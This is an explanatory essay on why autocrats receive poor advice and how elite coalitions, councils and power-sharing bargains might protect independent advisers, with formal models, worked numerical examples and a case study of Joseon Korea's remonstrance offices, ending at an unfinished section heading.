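# Elite coalitions and collective leadership as protectors of independent advice in autocracies

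## Why rulers get poor advice and who might protect an adviser

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free elections. The term covers monarchies, military juntas and one-party states. Autocrats depend on ministers, generals, intelligence officers and experts for information, but can dismiss, jail or kill them for what they say. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades that this combination leaves rulers badly informed. Under power-sharing, a ruler gives allies a share of offices, income and decisions in return for support. Research on this arrangement suggests that advisers might be protected by people inside the regime who are strong enough to make the ruler hesitate to punish them.

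### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave this problem its usual name, the dictator's dilemma. Wintrobe (1998) illustrated it with the Roman emperor Nero, who was most proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him all their prizes. Nero gave their delegates the first audience of the day and concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Because he could command applause, he could not learn from it whether he played well. Wintrobe argued that the more a ruler threatens people, the more they fear to say anything displeasing, and "the less the dictator knows what they are really thinking". He inferred that greater power gives a dictator more reason to be afraid. Wintrobe (2001) defined the dilemma as every dictator's insecurity about how much support he really has.

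*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with the fall of the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu. In December 1989 he walked out on a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in the town of Timişoara. A crowd in the same square had cheered him in 1968, but this one jeered, even though party officials had gathered it. Within four days he and his wife were dead. Gehlbach and colleagues accept that fear hides discontent, but they doubt that it must make rulers less secure, because the secret police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt.

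In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always receives public displays of support. An unpopular one receives them too with probability $q$, which rises with repression because frightened people pretend. If both sides start from a probability $p$ that the ruler is popular, a display of support moves their estimate to

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}.$$

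Let $p$ be 0.4. In a mild regime where $q$ is 0.1, cheering crowds raise the estimate to about 0.87. In a harsh one where $q$ is 0.9, they raise it only to 0.43, so the ruler learns almost nothing. The ruler can then pay to send out the security forces, possibly against no threat, or hold back and possibly fall. But repression also makes sending them out cheaper, so in the harshest regimes the ruler always does it and survives without knowing whether there was a threat. Ceauşescu's fall fits the middle range of repression, where applause is unreliable but the ruler still gambles on it.

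So Wintrobe's claim about security does not hold in every case. His claim about knowledge is an assumption of the model, and Gehlbach and colleagues think many scholars would treat it as axiomatic.

Both works are mainly about what the public hides. The mathematician Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, modelled what advisers hide. His ruler has a plan, say for the grain harvest, and corrects course whenever results depart from it:

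$$dv = \alpha(-v+e)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t.$$

Here $v$ is the real gap between result and plan, $e$ is the part of it that advisers conceal, $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, and the last term represents random shocks such as bad weather. The ruler sees only $v-e$. If the harvest falls ten million tons short and officials conceal eight, the ruler corrects for two. Over time the policy drives the *reported* gap towards zero, so the real gap settles at about $e$, the amount concealed.

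Putkaradze also assumes that the lie never shrinks. An adviser who turned honest would have to explain why the figures had suddenly got worse, and the ruler would take the explanation for incompetence or something more sinister. Under these assumptions, the ruler controls events well for a few months to a year. Then the country deteriorates over many years while the ruler still believes the government is doing a reasonable, if not perfect, job. Putkaradze matched the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, which is a weak test because it covers one product in one country. The results also depend heavily on the assumption about lies, since the system becomes more stable when he lets advisers quietly take back small ones. Still, the assumption is plausible enough to suggest that protection may come too late if it reaches an adviser only after years of false reports, because honesty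 would then expose the earlier reports.

### Able advisers and loyal ones

Fear explains why people who know the truth keep it to themselves, but the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked why the people around a ruler so often don't know the truth. Gehlbach credits their "Dictators and Their Viziers" (a vizier was a chief minister in many Muslim states) with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) extends the idea to show how a regime can get worse over time.

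In their model, a ruler is sometimes vulnerable and sometimes safe, and cannot tell which. A costly precaution guarantees survival, but a vulnerable ruler who doesn't take it falls. The ruler therefore appoints an adviser to judge the danger, and chooses how competent that adviser will be. If an adviser who sees danger reports it, the ruler takes the precaution, survives and pays the adviser's wage. The adviser can instead say all is well and hope for a better post under the next ruler. If the ruler survives anyway, the lie is discovered and the adviser loses his wage.

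An illustrative example shows why a competent adviser is dangerous to a ruler. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five. When an adviser whose judgement is right 95 percent of the time sees danger, he can be about 83 percent sure it is real, compared with about 27 percent for an adviser who is right only 60 percent of the time. The able adviser will risk falsely telling the ruler he is safe if the next ruler offers a little over 1.2 times his present wage, while the weak adviser needs an offer of nearly 3.7 times. The weak adviser stays loyal because he cannot tell when treason would work, and an insecure ruler prefers him for that reason.

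Repression strengthens a ruler's preference for loyalty. In the 2026 model, a ruler who has killed or jailed opponents can expect the same treatment after losing power, so he fears losing it more and values loyalty more. Worse advisers lead to worse policy, and through a series of rational choices the ruler ends up in what Egorov and Sonin call an "informational bubble". Their main example is Vladimir Putin, who appointed as many as seven former bodyguards to high government positions and, before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, ignored military and foreign-policy experts who did not fully support the war.

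Examples picked after a disaster are weak evidence, and Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that every disastrous decision had justifications beforehand. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) reviews more systematic evidence, most of it from China. Bai and Zhou found that the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's purge of 1966 to 1976, replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre ones. Mattingly studied 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found that promotions depend less on combat experience and more on political loyalty when leaders worry more about domestic threats than foreign ones. Findings on the civilian party after Mao conflict. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim credit job rotation and internal promotion with keeping the party out of the trap, while Shih, Adolph and Liu found that nepotism played a major role in promotions at the very top.

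The theory implies that shielding advisers is risky, because a ruler who cannot dismiss an honest adviser cannot dismiss a treacherous one either, and may not be able to tell them apart. Egorov and Sonin observe that a ruler who relies on information someone else gathered privately is in effect sharing power with that person. Other sources do not solve this problem, since secret services want power and rents of their own, and a free press informs citizens as well as the ruler. Rule by committee does not guarantee good advice either. Egorov and Sonin's list of disasters includes the Argentine junta's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, which ended in defeat and was soon followed by the fall of the regime.

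### Independence without a court

*Adviser independence* means an adviser's ability to report unwelcome findings without being punished, replaced or altered for it. *Tampering* means changing what an adviser reports through threats, appointments, control over the adviser's sources or, for an AI system, changes to its instructions, data or training. An independent adviser may still be wrong, and a ruler may hear correct advice and act against it.

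Suppose a ruler sincerely wants the truth and decrees that nobody will suffer for telling it. The ruler has no reason to break this promise until bad news arrives. The ruler can then cancel the decree, or leave it in force and charge the adviser with something else, and the judges who would hear the adviser's complaint owe their posts to the ruler. Advisers can foresee this, so they keep quiet from the start and the decree has no effect.

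The political scientist Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that a defining feature of dictatorship is that no independent authority can enforce agreements among the ruler, the ruler's allies and the security forces, and disputes are ultimately settled by violence. Economists call this a commitment problem. The fewer constraints a ruler faces, the less anyone can believe the ruler's promises, including those the ruler would like to keep. Egorov and Sonin add that rulers may refuse to make even small concessions that would benefit themselves, because they fear that anyone given a little power will use it to take the rest.

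The remaining possible protectors are people who could punish the ruler for breaking the promise. The inner circle is the group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power and whose members could together remove the ruler. Party organs, such as a politburo or central committee, have fixed members, meetings and rules, and the military has weapons. These groups overlap, since a defence minister may also sit on the politburo.

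Regime insiders remove rulers far more often than crowds do. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day and lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and he could establish how 303 of them fell. Of those, insiders from the inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, whether or not soldiers carried them out, so they include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

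The 68 percent is a share of forced exits only, since Svolik leaves out natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and constitutional votes by ruling bodies. The count also doesn't show how often rulers who cheat their allies get away with it, and some clearly do. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke. Svolik argues that each had already become too powerful for his inner circle to remove. Most important for advisers, the figures show that insiders removed rulers but not why they did it. If a general deposes a president over the army's budget, we still don't know whether generals would do the same to protect an adviser.

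### What an elite needs in order to protect an adviser

Protecting an adviser therefore takes more than power over the ruler. The elite must also want honest advice and be able to detect tampering, act together, and survive the consequences.

A ruler's allies can find it hard to tell when an adviser has been pressured, because the ruler can make threats in private and a frightened adviser's report looks much like an honest one. Svolik argues that politburos and ruling councils help because they have rules on membership, jurisdiction and procedure, and allies can notice when the ruler breaks those rules. This works well for detecting a dismissal or a cancelled meeting, but less well when someone quietly drops a source from the briefing.

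Whether insiders would want to protect an adviser is at least as uncertain. They can lose a great deal when a misinformed ruler blunders, and Egorov and Sonin count the regime's own functionaries among those harmed by the invasion of Ukraine. But a minister with failures to hide has good reason to prefer an adviser who misses them. Putkaradze points out that when a ruler looks for information beyond the closest advisers, those advisers may block it. Soldiers have their own interests too. León, whose work Egorov and Sonin cite, found that armies stage coups more often where military spending is a smaller share of the economy. An elite might also want to *capture* the adviser, which means that one faction controls the adviser and uses the advice against the ruler or rivals.

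Allies who see tampering and object to it still have to act at the same time, usually without being able to discuss it safely, and a ruler can keep them apart by playing one faction against another. They may also fear that if they remove the ruler, they will be the next to go. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin illustrate this problem with a small example, built with Stalin and his lieutenants in mind. Five leaders hold power in the proportions 20, 10, 5, 4 and 3, and any group with more than half of the total can eliminate the rest. The four weaker leaders hold 22 out of 42, enough to remove the strongest. Once he is gone, however, the three weakest hold 12 out of the remaining 22, enough to remove the man with 10. He foresees this and refuses to join, so the strongest leader is safe even though the other four together could remove him. Soviet leaders did eliminate one another. Of the 40 people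 who joined the Politburo between 1919 and 1952, 17 died in executions that the Politburo itself had decided.

A weakness on any one of these points can leave an adviser exposed, even if the elite is strong on the others. For example, a politburo with the power to depose its leader offers no protection to an economist whose forecasts are unwelcome to its own members.

The same holds for AI advisers, which are AI systems that give analysis or recommendations directly to a ruler, a cabinet or a ruling committee. Governments in the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan have begun to install them. An AI adviser has no family to threaten and no prospect of a post under the next ruler. But somebody writes its instructions, chooses its data and decides how to train it, and that person can change what it reports without dismissing anyone. If that person is an official rather than the ruler, he has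 the same fears and prospects as a human adviser.

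## How allies can restrain a ruler

Allies can protect an adviser only if the ruler fears how they would respond to interference. Their threat to remove the ruler is *credible* if he believes they would carry it out with a fair chance of success. Most research on such threats is about what makes a ruler share offices and money as he promised. Much of the reasoning also applies to a promise to leave an adviser alone, because no court will enforce either promise.

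### Sharing spoils and sharing power

A ruler can be generous without giving up any power. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) count a deal as power sharing only if it divides the spoils of office and shifts power so that the ruler would suffer for breaking it. Saudi Arabia offers its citizens well-paid public jobs if they don't organise politically. The jobs give them no way to stop the state from withdrawing the offer, so Meng and colleagues class the bargain as a pure transfer of spoils. An economist with a large salary and a grand title at the presidential palace likewise has no way to stop the ruler from taking them away.

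An institution can sometimes make a ruler worse off for breaking a promise. After 1688 the English Crown could not finance its government without Parliament, and some dictators obey their courts because the appearance of law attracts investment. In most autocracies, though, rulers face what Meng and colleagues describe as a Catch-22. A ruler hands a promise to an institution to make it believable, but nobody believes it because the ruler could easily close the institution or fill it with lackeys. In 2019 Sudan's military promised elections within 39 months, and in 2022 it still ruled the country. Parties founded by a sitting president tend to be his personal instruments, while parties older than the regime have their own power base.

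Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a ruler only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and leaves the ruler less discretion. By this standard, a consultative council of retired dignitaries would not constrain a ruler, however good its rules were. Where institutions are weak, any penalty has to come from people who could overthrow the ruler.

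### A bargain backed by the threat of rebellion

Boix and Svolik (2009) asked why dictators set up parties, committees of notables and even parliaments that might constrain them. Their full answer, *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013), models a ruler who promises his allies a share $\beta$ of the regime's income. The regime receives income only in good times, which occur with probability $p$ in each period.

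In a regime that depends on oil revenue, the ruler sees the accounts but his allies may not. If he pays them nothing and blames the oil price, those who can't see the accounts may not know whether he is telling the truth or has kept the money.

The allies' remedy is to join a rebellion. A challenger offers $b$ to those who desert the ruler, which they collect if the rebellion succeeds, and they suffer a penalty $r$ if it fails. The ruler's own share of power is $\lambda$, and $\kappa_0$ is the size of the coalition, himself included, that he needs behind him to govern. Against a ruler who pays nothing, a rebellion succeeds with probability

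$$\varphi = 1-\frac{\lambda b+\kappa_0 r}{b+r}.$$

The formula has to account for the fact that allies act on private signals. Each has his own impression of how vulnerable the ruler is, and must guess what the others will do. One way to derive it starts with an ally who is exactly undecided. He doesn't know whether he is gloomier or more hopeful than his colleagues, so any turnout, from nobody to everybody, looks equally likely to him. If success requires a fraction $x$ of the allies to desert, he expects it with probability $1-x$, and he breaks even when $(1-x)b = xr$, which gives $x = b/(b+r)$. The allies together hold $\kappa_0-\lambda$, so desertion on that scale leaves the ruler with

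$$\kappa_0-(\kappa_0-\lambda)\frac{b}{b+r}=\frac{\lambda b+\kappa_0 r}{b+r}.$$

If the support he needs is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then $\varphi$ is the probability that he needs more than this. A better offer from the challenger raises $\varphi$, and a harsher penalty lowers it. A larger $\lambda$ also lowers $\varphi$, because a ruler with more power of his own loses less when his allies leave.

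Now take the ruler's side in good times, and set his income at 1. If he pays, he keeps $1-\beta$ and stays in office. If he cheats, he keeps everything, provided he survives the rebellion. Let $V$ be the value to him of being in office next period, and $\delta$ his patience, meaning the weight he gives to next period's income compared with this period's. Paying is at least as good as cheating when

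$$1-\beta+\delta V \ge (1-\varphi)(1+\delta V), \quad\text{or}\quad \varphi(1+\delta V)\ge\beta.$$

The left side of the shorter version is what the ruler can expect to lose through rebellion, and the right side is what he gains by not paying.

Institutions matter because they change $V$. Suppose that a council or legislature lets the allies verify the ruler's claims about the state of the economy. They then have no reason to rebel in genuinely bad times, an honest ruler is safe, and $V = p(1-\beta)/(1-\delta)$. The ruler keeps his promise if

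$$\delta \ge \frac{\beta-\varphi}{\beta-\varphi+\varphi p(1-\beta)}.$$

Without an institution, the allies have to rebel whenever they receive nothing, because otherwise the ruler would always plead poverty. An honest ruler therefore faces a rebellion in every bad period. Office is worth less to him, and he needs more patience to keep his promise:

$$\delta \ge \frac{\beta-\varphi}{(\beta-\varphi)\left[1-(1-p)\varphi\right]+\varphi p(1-\beta)}.$$

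Both conditions apply when $\varphi$ is smaller than $\beta$. If $\varphi$ is larger, rebellion is so likely to succeed that even a ruler who does not care about the future will pay.

An example shows how much the balance of power matters. Suppose the challenger's offer equals the penalty for failure ($b=r$), $\kappa_0 = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.5$, $p = 0.5$, and the ruler's actual patience is $\delta = 0.75$.

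| Ruler's own power $\lambda$ | Chance a rebellion succeeds $\varphi$ | Patience needed with institutions | Patience needed without | Does a ruler with $\delta = 0.75$ share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 | Yes, in both cases |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.82 | Only with institutions |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.89 | No, in neither case |

At $\lambda = 0.6$, the ruler gains 0.5 by cheating. With an institution, his expected loss from cheating is 0.525, so he pays. Without one, office is worth less and the expected loss is about 0.46, so he cheats. In this example, an institution changes his choice only when $\lambda$ is between about 0.53 and 0.63. Below that range, the allies are strong enough to make him keep his promise without verifying anything, and above it, he cheats even if they can catch him.

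The ruler also gains from the institution. At $\lambda = 0.4$ he would share in any case, but without an institution he has a one-in-five chance of losing power in each period even though he never breaks a promise. Office is worth 0.625 to him without the institution and 1.0 when his allies can check his claims, so a self-interested dictator might create a body that monitors him.

### An adviser whose reports the allies can read

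Boix and Svolik write about councils, parties and legislatures. Their model can be read to imply that an independent adviser could serve the same purpose, though they do not claim this themselves. The allies need a reliable way to know whether times are really bad. A chief economist could tell them, if every ally saw the report and knew that the others had seen it. An adviser who briefs only the ruler does not help the bargain, since the ruler already knows whether times are bad.

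The ruler can have reason to keep his promise even if the adviser is sometimes wrong. Suppose the adviser always recognises good times but sometimes mistakes bad times for good ones, and the allies rebel against a ruler who has nothing to give them. In the example with $\lambda = 0.6$, the ruler still prefers to keep his promise as long as the adviser makes this mistake in no more than about 28 percent of bad periods.

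Tampering does far more damage. If the ruler can make the adviser report bad times in a good year, he keeps the allies' share and faces no rebellion. The allies would have to treat interference with the adviser as they treat non-payment, and they would have to notice it. Let $d$ be the probability that they do. The ruler leaves the adviser alone only if

$$d\,\varphi(1+\delta V)\ge\beta.$$

At $\lambda = 0.4$ the allies must catch tampering at least 71 percent of the time, and at $\lambda = 0.6$ at least 95 percent. They therefore need much better detection against a stronger ruler, who can presumably also hide his actions more easily. They might detect dismissals at the higher rate, but probably not private warnings or quiet changes to a model's instructions.

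The extension also shows that the allies have a narrow interest in honest advice. They want to know how much money there is because the ruler owes them part of it. The model gives them no reason to defend a report on famine in a distant province.

### Evidence that institutions stabilise dictatorships

Boix and Svolik argue that institutions make dictatorships more stable because, in their model, allies who can check a ruler's claims have less need to rebel. According to Meng, a central finding of research on authoritarian regimes is that institutionalised dictatorships tend to be the most stable. This pattern is broadly consistent with Boix and Svolik's argument, but other explanations also fit it.

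Causation may run the other way, since soldiers who seize power often close the legislature, and a country that recently had a coup is more likely to have another. Wealth and the strength of the ruling party could also affect both whether a legislature survives and the risk of a coup.

Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, point out a problem with testing the theory. If political actors keep an institution alive only when it suits them, the conditions that sustain it may produce the outcomes that researchers credit to it. In the Boix–Svolik model, the balance of power determines both whether a ruler respects a legislature and whether a rebellion would succeed, so comparing regimes with and without legislatures can't isolate the legislature's effect. The comparison also leaves out some of the bodies closest to the ruler. Boix and Svolik note that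 dictatorships with neither parties nor legislatures often still have a ruling council or politburo, which may restrain the ruler.

Official statistics would be a closer test of honest advice, because a statistical office is a kind of adviser whose work the whole elite can read. But better statistics in dictatorships with legislatures and parties would not prove that these institutions protect honest advice. Good statistics require money and trained staff, and states that can afford them may also be better at running parties and parliaments. A country can also keep technically excellent accounts and still suppress an embarrassing number.

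### Contested and established dictatorships

The worked example holds $\lambda$ fixed, but real rulers try to increase it. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models a dictator who uses his position to gain power at his allies' expense while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. Two kinds of regime can result. In a *contested* dictatorship, the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler, so he has to share power. In an *established* dictatorship, he has accumulated so much power that the threat no longer restrains him.

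A ruler whose allies can still remove him may become unassailable because they observe his moves imperfectly and a coup is dangerous for those who attempt it. They may let a doubtful appointment pass rather than risk their lives over it. Suppose that a ruler needs ten successful power grabs to become unassailable, and that each carries a 10 percent chance of a coup that removes him. He has about a 35 percent chance of getting through all ten. At these odds, most rulers who try will fall, some of them early, and the survivors may rule for decades. This helps explain why dictators' time in office varies so much, and Svolik counts that explanation among the theory's main achievements.

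Secrecy probably explains only part of why allies fail to restrain a ruler. Other insiders usually see a purge happen, and many still do nothing. Small steps may be harder to resist than hidden ones. In the earlier example, a rise in $\lambda$ of 0.05 lowers a rebellion's chance of success by only 2.5 percentage points. No single step seems worth a coup, yet somewhere between 0.60 and 0.65 the ruler stops sharing, even with institutions in place. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that scholars should study personalisation as an incremental concentration of authority in one executive, because fixed regime labels hide the change while it is under way. This problem affects Svolik's own 2012 book, which used China as an example of regular, institutionalised leadership changes. Xi Jinping's later rise made that description hard to maintain.

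A ruler who starts out weak has to share power early, before he consolidates control, while one who starts out strong may never have to. Meng and colleagues contrast Ahmadou Ahidjo, Cameroon's first president, who lacked broad support and was vulnerable to being deposed, with Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire, whom people regarded as the father of the nation. The best time for an adviser to win protection is therefore the opening years of a regime, when the ruler still needs his allies and they can still demand that he leave the statistics office alone. But the ruler also has the most reason in those years to fear that a rival will use an independent office against him. Later, anything that lets him do without his allies, perhaps including AI, weakens the threat on which the protection depends.

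### What supporters expect of one another

Boix and Svolik give a large role to institutions. One objection is that shared expectations restrain the ruler and the institution merely gives people a place to form them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, develops this view by considering a leader who needs captains to fight his rivals. Battles come at random, and between them the leader can enjoy the state's revenue without the captains' help, so he is tempted not to pay them. If the captains never speak to each other, a leader who cheats one of them loses only that man's support. If they gather at a court, they can all learn of the cheating from a single complaint or even an unexpected absence.

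Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik reduce the argument to a model with a leader and two notables, which can be illustrated with numbers that satisfy their conditions. The leader faces two successive challenges. He is certain to survive each one if both notables help, has a 70 percent chance if only one does, and falls if neither does. Helping costs a notable 4.5 each time. If the leader survives both challenges, each notable receives 5 and the leader receives 10. Helping twice costs a notable 9, so each needs a wage of 4 after the first challenge to make the effort worthwhile.

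Paying both notables leaves the leader with 2. If he cheats one and the other doesn't find out, he pays only one wage and has a 70 percent chance of earning 10, so his expected gain is 3. He will therefore cheat, and notables who foresee this won't help him. But if each notable can see what the other received, and both expect to desert after any cheating, a leader who cheats gets nothing, so he pays both.

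Institutions again make a difference only for leaders of middling strength. With these numbers, a leader whose chance of surviving with only one notable's support is below 60 percent needs both notables so badly that they can trust him even without institutions. If that chance is above 90 percent, each notable would rather help him whatever he has done, so the threat to withhold help disappears.

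Myerson also distinguishes between a court that can only refuse to fight next time and one that can depose the leader at once. In his numerical example, a state yields revenue of 90 a year, and challengers arrive every five years on average. When rivals bring 30 captains each, a leader does best with 30 of his own, who cost him 75 a year. Continuing on those terms is worth 100 to him, while cheating them all and keeping the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrives is worth 360. To recruit captains, he therefore has to give them the power to remove him immediately, because they could not trust him if they could only refuse to fight the next challenger.

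Elites may struggle to protect advisers if their only sanction is to support the ruler less enthusiastically. A ruler who expects years of calm can silence an economist now and worry about his ministers' loyalty later.

Myerson calls the standards that supporters hold their leader to his *personal constitution*. These can include rules about more than pay, if the courtiers treat breaking such a rule as equivalent to cheating one of them. A formal constitution gains force in this way, particularly when the leader has proclaimed his obedience to it while winning his supporters' trust. An adviser's independence could be protected in the same way. A law against removing the economist would do little to protect him alone, but it might do much more if ministers saw his dismissal as a sign that they would lose their own posts next.

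In Myerson's theory, however, a ruler's allies may keep their confidence in him even if he mistreats an independent adviser. Myerson stresses that the limits of a court's protection are partly arbitrary, and that a leader can safely cheat people whom the courtiers consider outsiders. Technical experts may well count as outsiders. Collective leaderships could be especially reluctant to admit experts, because members who divide the spoils equally must give each newcomer a full share. When Myerson replaces his leader with a council of equals, the group in his example shrinks from 30 members to 18.

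This undermines Boix and Svolik less than it first appears, since neither model gives an institution any force of its own. In both, an institution works by spreading information among people who could punish the ruler. Myerson's account is more damaging to the belief that a well-drafted charter could protect an adviser without anyone to enforce it. The account is weak at prediction, however, because trust and distrust can both sustain themselves among the same people with the same interests, and in the theory culture and history determine which prevails.

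Myerson also treats tyrants such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who abused their own courtiers, as exceptions that arise when early supporters misjudge a leader. Svolik's account of established dictators suggests that such tyrants are not so rare, because supporters may judge a leader correctly at first and still lose their hold on him over the next ten years.

### Arming the people who restrain the ruler

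Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, points out that whatever enables an ally to defend his share of power also enables him to take the ruler's. In 1979 a peace agreement in Chad divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties and called for them to merge their forces. Before they did so, the defence minister turned his troops on the government, and by 1982 he had won. Across Africa, members of ethnic groups with posts in the central government attempt coups more often than members of excluded groups, and succeed more often. Many leaders keep the defence portfolio for themselves or give it only to members of their own party.

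In Paine's model, sharing power guarantees the opposition a minimum income and also raises its chance of winning a revolt, which lets it demand more. Both sides might prefer a deal in which the opposition promised not to use its new strength to the full, but the opposition, like the ruler, cannot make its promises credible. A ruler who foresees this may refuse to share power and accept a revolt, because he would rather fight from a strong position than bargain from a weak one. This result depends on the assumption that the ruler values the income he expects over his lifetime. A ruler who cared only about survival would share power whenever doing so kept him in office, but Paine's ruler may refuse if staying in office that way would leave him with little income.

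Meng and colleagues identify three conditions under which allies can restrain a ruler through power-sharing. The allies must be able to punish a ruler who refuses to share power, and they must be willing to leave him in place if he does share it. The ruler must also prefer governing under constraints to the risks of governing without them. Researchers disagree about how often these conditions hold. Roessler, whose work they review, expects power-sharing in Africa to lead to conflict because rulers' promises there are weak even after a deal. Meng's own work on the region predicts stability, because a real share in government stops the ruler from consolidating power and gives allies reason to wait for future income.

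One reply to Paine is that some concessions endanger a ruler more than others. Giving an ally the defence ministry also gives that ally soldiers. Paine notes that legislators are farther from the centre of power than senior cabinet ministers, and that European kings once required nobles to attend court so they could watch them. Sharing an adviser's reports with allies gives them no troops, so it should alarm a ruler less than most concessions.

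Meng and colleagues warn that elites who can use a party or legislature to coordinate against a ruler's misconduct may also be able to coordinate against him when he has done nothing wrong. When allies all see a frank report on falling revenue and unpaid soldiers, each learns that the ruler is vulnerable and that the others know it too. Reports about crop yields or public health seem safer to circulate than reports about the army's loyalty, although a bad enough harvest can also threaten a regime.

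In an extension of Paine's model, the ruler occasionally gets a chance to go back on the deal, and a stronger opposition makes those chances rarer. Arming the allies can then preserve an agreement that would otherwise collapse, provided it does not tempt them to attack or make the ruler unwilling to share. The theory therefore implies that a middle range of allied strength, rather than weakness, is best for peace and for advisers. The width of that range will differ between regimes.

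Some allies can punish a ruler without soldiers, by moving their capital abroad, hiding it, or declining to invest. Meng and colleagues cite Wang's finding that courts enforce the law better in Chinese regions where foreign investors, who can leave more easily, outweigh domestic ones. Investors who need reliable figures could conceivably protect a statistician in the same way. However, they would be protecting only the figures they use, and might not notice the loss of others.

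### Leaving the risk to someone else

Restraining a ruler benefits all his allies, including those who take no part. Suppose that twelve ministers each lose 2 when the ruler corrupts their shared source of information, and that any one of them could prevent this by confronting him but would lose 10 for doing so. Together they lose 24 if nobody speaks, so the group is better off if someone does. But the minister who speaks loses 10 to avoid losing 2, so each hopes that a colleague will do it. Economists call this *free riding*. It can allow a ruler to concentrate power even when all his allies see what he is doing, dislike it, and could stop him if they acted together.

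The number and rank of the people who share power may be a poor guide to how well they restrain the ruler. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that a lack of cohesion can deprive regime members of influence even where power-sharing is pervasive. A cabinet of powerful ministers who distrust one another might protect an adviser less well than a small group of old comrades.

Regular meetings can make it easier for allies to oppose a ruler together. If twelve ministers have to vote on an adviser's dismissal, those who vote against it share the risk, and they can learn where the others stand without starting a conspiracy. Habit may help as well. Song, in *Trends in Political Science Research*, reviews work from 2018 to 2025 and finds studies that explain elite behaviour by routine and contingency as well as by rational calculation. Officials who have always read the adviser's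 report on a Monday might object when it stops arriving, before working out whether objecting is in their interest.

The Boix–Svolik model largely avoids free riding by assuming that the challenger's offer $b$ goes to allies who join the rebellion, which gives each a private reason to take the risk. If $b$ is zero, a rebellion succeeds with probability $1-\kappa_0$, or 0.2 in the example, however little power the ruler himself holds. No ally then gains by deserting, so the rebellion succeeds only if the ruler's whole coalition is too small to save him.

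Allies who defend an adviser usually get no such reward. A minister who saves the chief economist shares the better forecasts with his colleagues but bears the ruler's lasting suspicion alone. The person most likely to offer him more is a rival who wants to replace the ruler and can cite the economist's treatment as a respectable reason.

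## Joseon Korea's official critics of the king

The Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910, employed officials whose duty was to tell the king when he was wrong. Confucian writers called this duty *remonstrance*, and by the end of the fifteenth century three offices shared it. King Yeonsangun killed many of the critics who served in these offices, then closed the offices or cut them back. In 1506 his own high officials deposed him, and the offices returned. Thirteen years later, however, men who had benefited from the coup helped to destroy the leading critic of the day, which makes it harder to read the coup as an elite protecting independent advisers.

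### The three offices

The Saheonbu, or Office of the Inspector-General, investigated officials and impeached them for misconduct. The Saganwon, or Office of the Censor-General, criticised the king's decisions and behaviour. The Hongmungwan, or Office of Special Advisors, looked after the royal library and lectured the king on the Confucian classics. Its members also took up criticism, although the law code did not assign them that task. Like the State Councillors, the kingdom's highest ministers, even a junior member of the Saganwon could put his opinion to the king (Kim Sung-moon, 2002, *Between Confucian Ideology and the State*).

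Most of the critics were young men of modest rank with strong academic reputations, and they faced closer checks of character and family than other appointees. *Government by Remonstrance*, an account of the dynasty's first reign, explains that the offices typically recruited men before they could be corrupted. The Hongmungwan chose its members from a list of candidates preselected by officials. Shin (신, 2023), in *조선전기 초택(抄擇) 인사 운영과 『홍문록(弘文錄)』*, describes this practice as unique to that office.

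The critics also had some control over other officials' careers. A man newly named to a lower-ranking post needed the approval of the Saheonbu and the Saganwon. They had no veto over senior ministers, but they could accuse them. According to *Three Organs of Opinion and the Punishments of Scholar-officials in Joseon Korea*, an accused official had to offer his resignation even if he was innocent, and the king decided the punishment if he was guilty. When the king ignored the critics, they could resign together, which stopped their offices' work and made the quarrel public.

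Historians also attended court and kept draft records of what everyone said and did. After a king died, officials used these drafts to compile the annals of his reign. The reigning king was not supposed to read the drafts, because a historian who expected him to read them would write what the king wanted to see.

*Government by Remonstrance* concludes that the system depended in the end on the king's willingness to listen. Taejo, the founder of the dynasty, once noticed that a critic had grown nervous and stopped talking, so he gathered his advisers and promised not to punish anyone for honest advice. Another time, he tired of a critic's complaints about a building project and sent him to do hard labour on the capital's southern gate. In 1398 he ordered home the critics who had followed him to a hot spring.

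### The purges of 1498 and 1504

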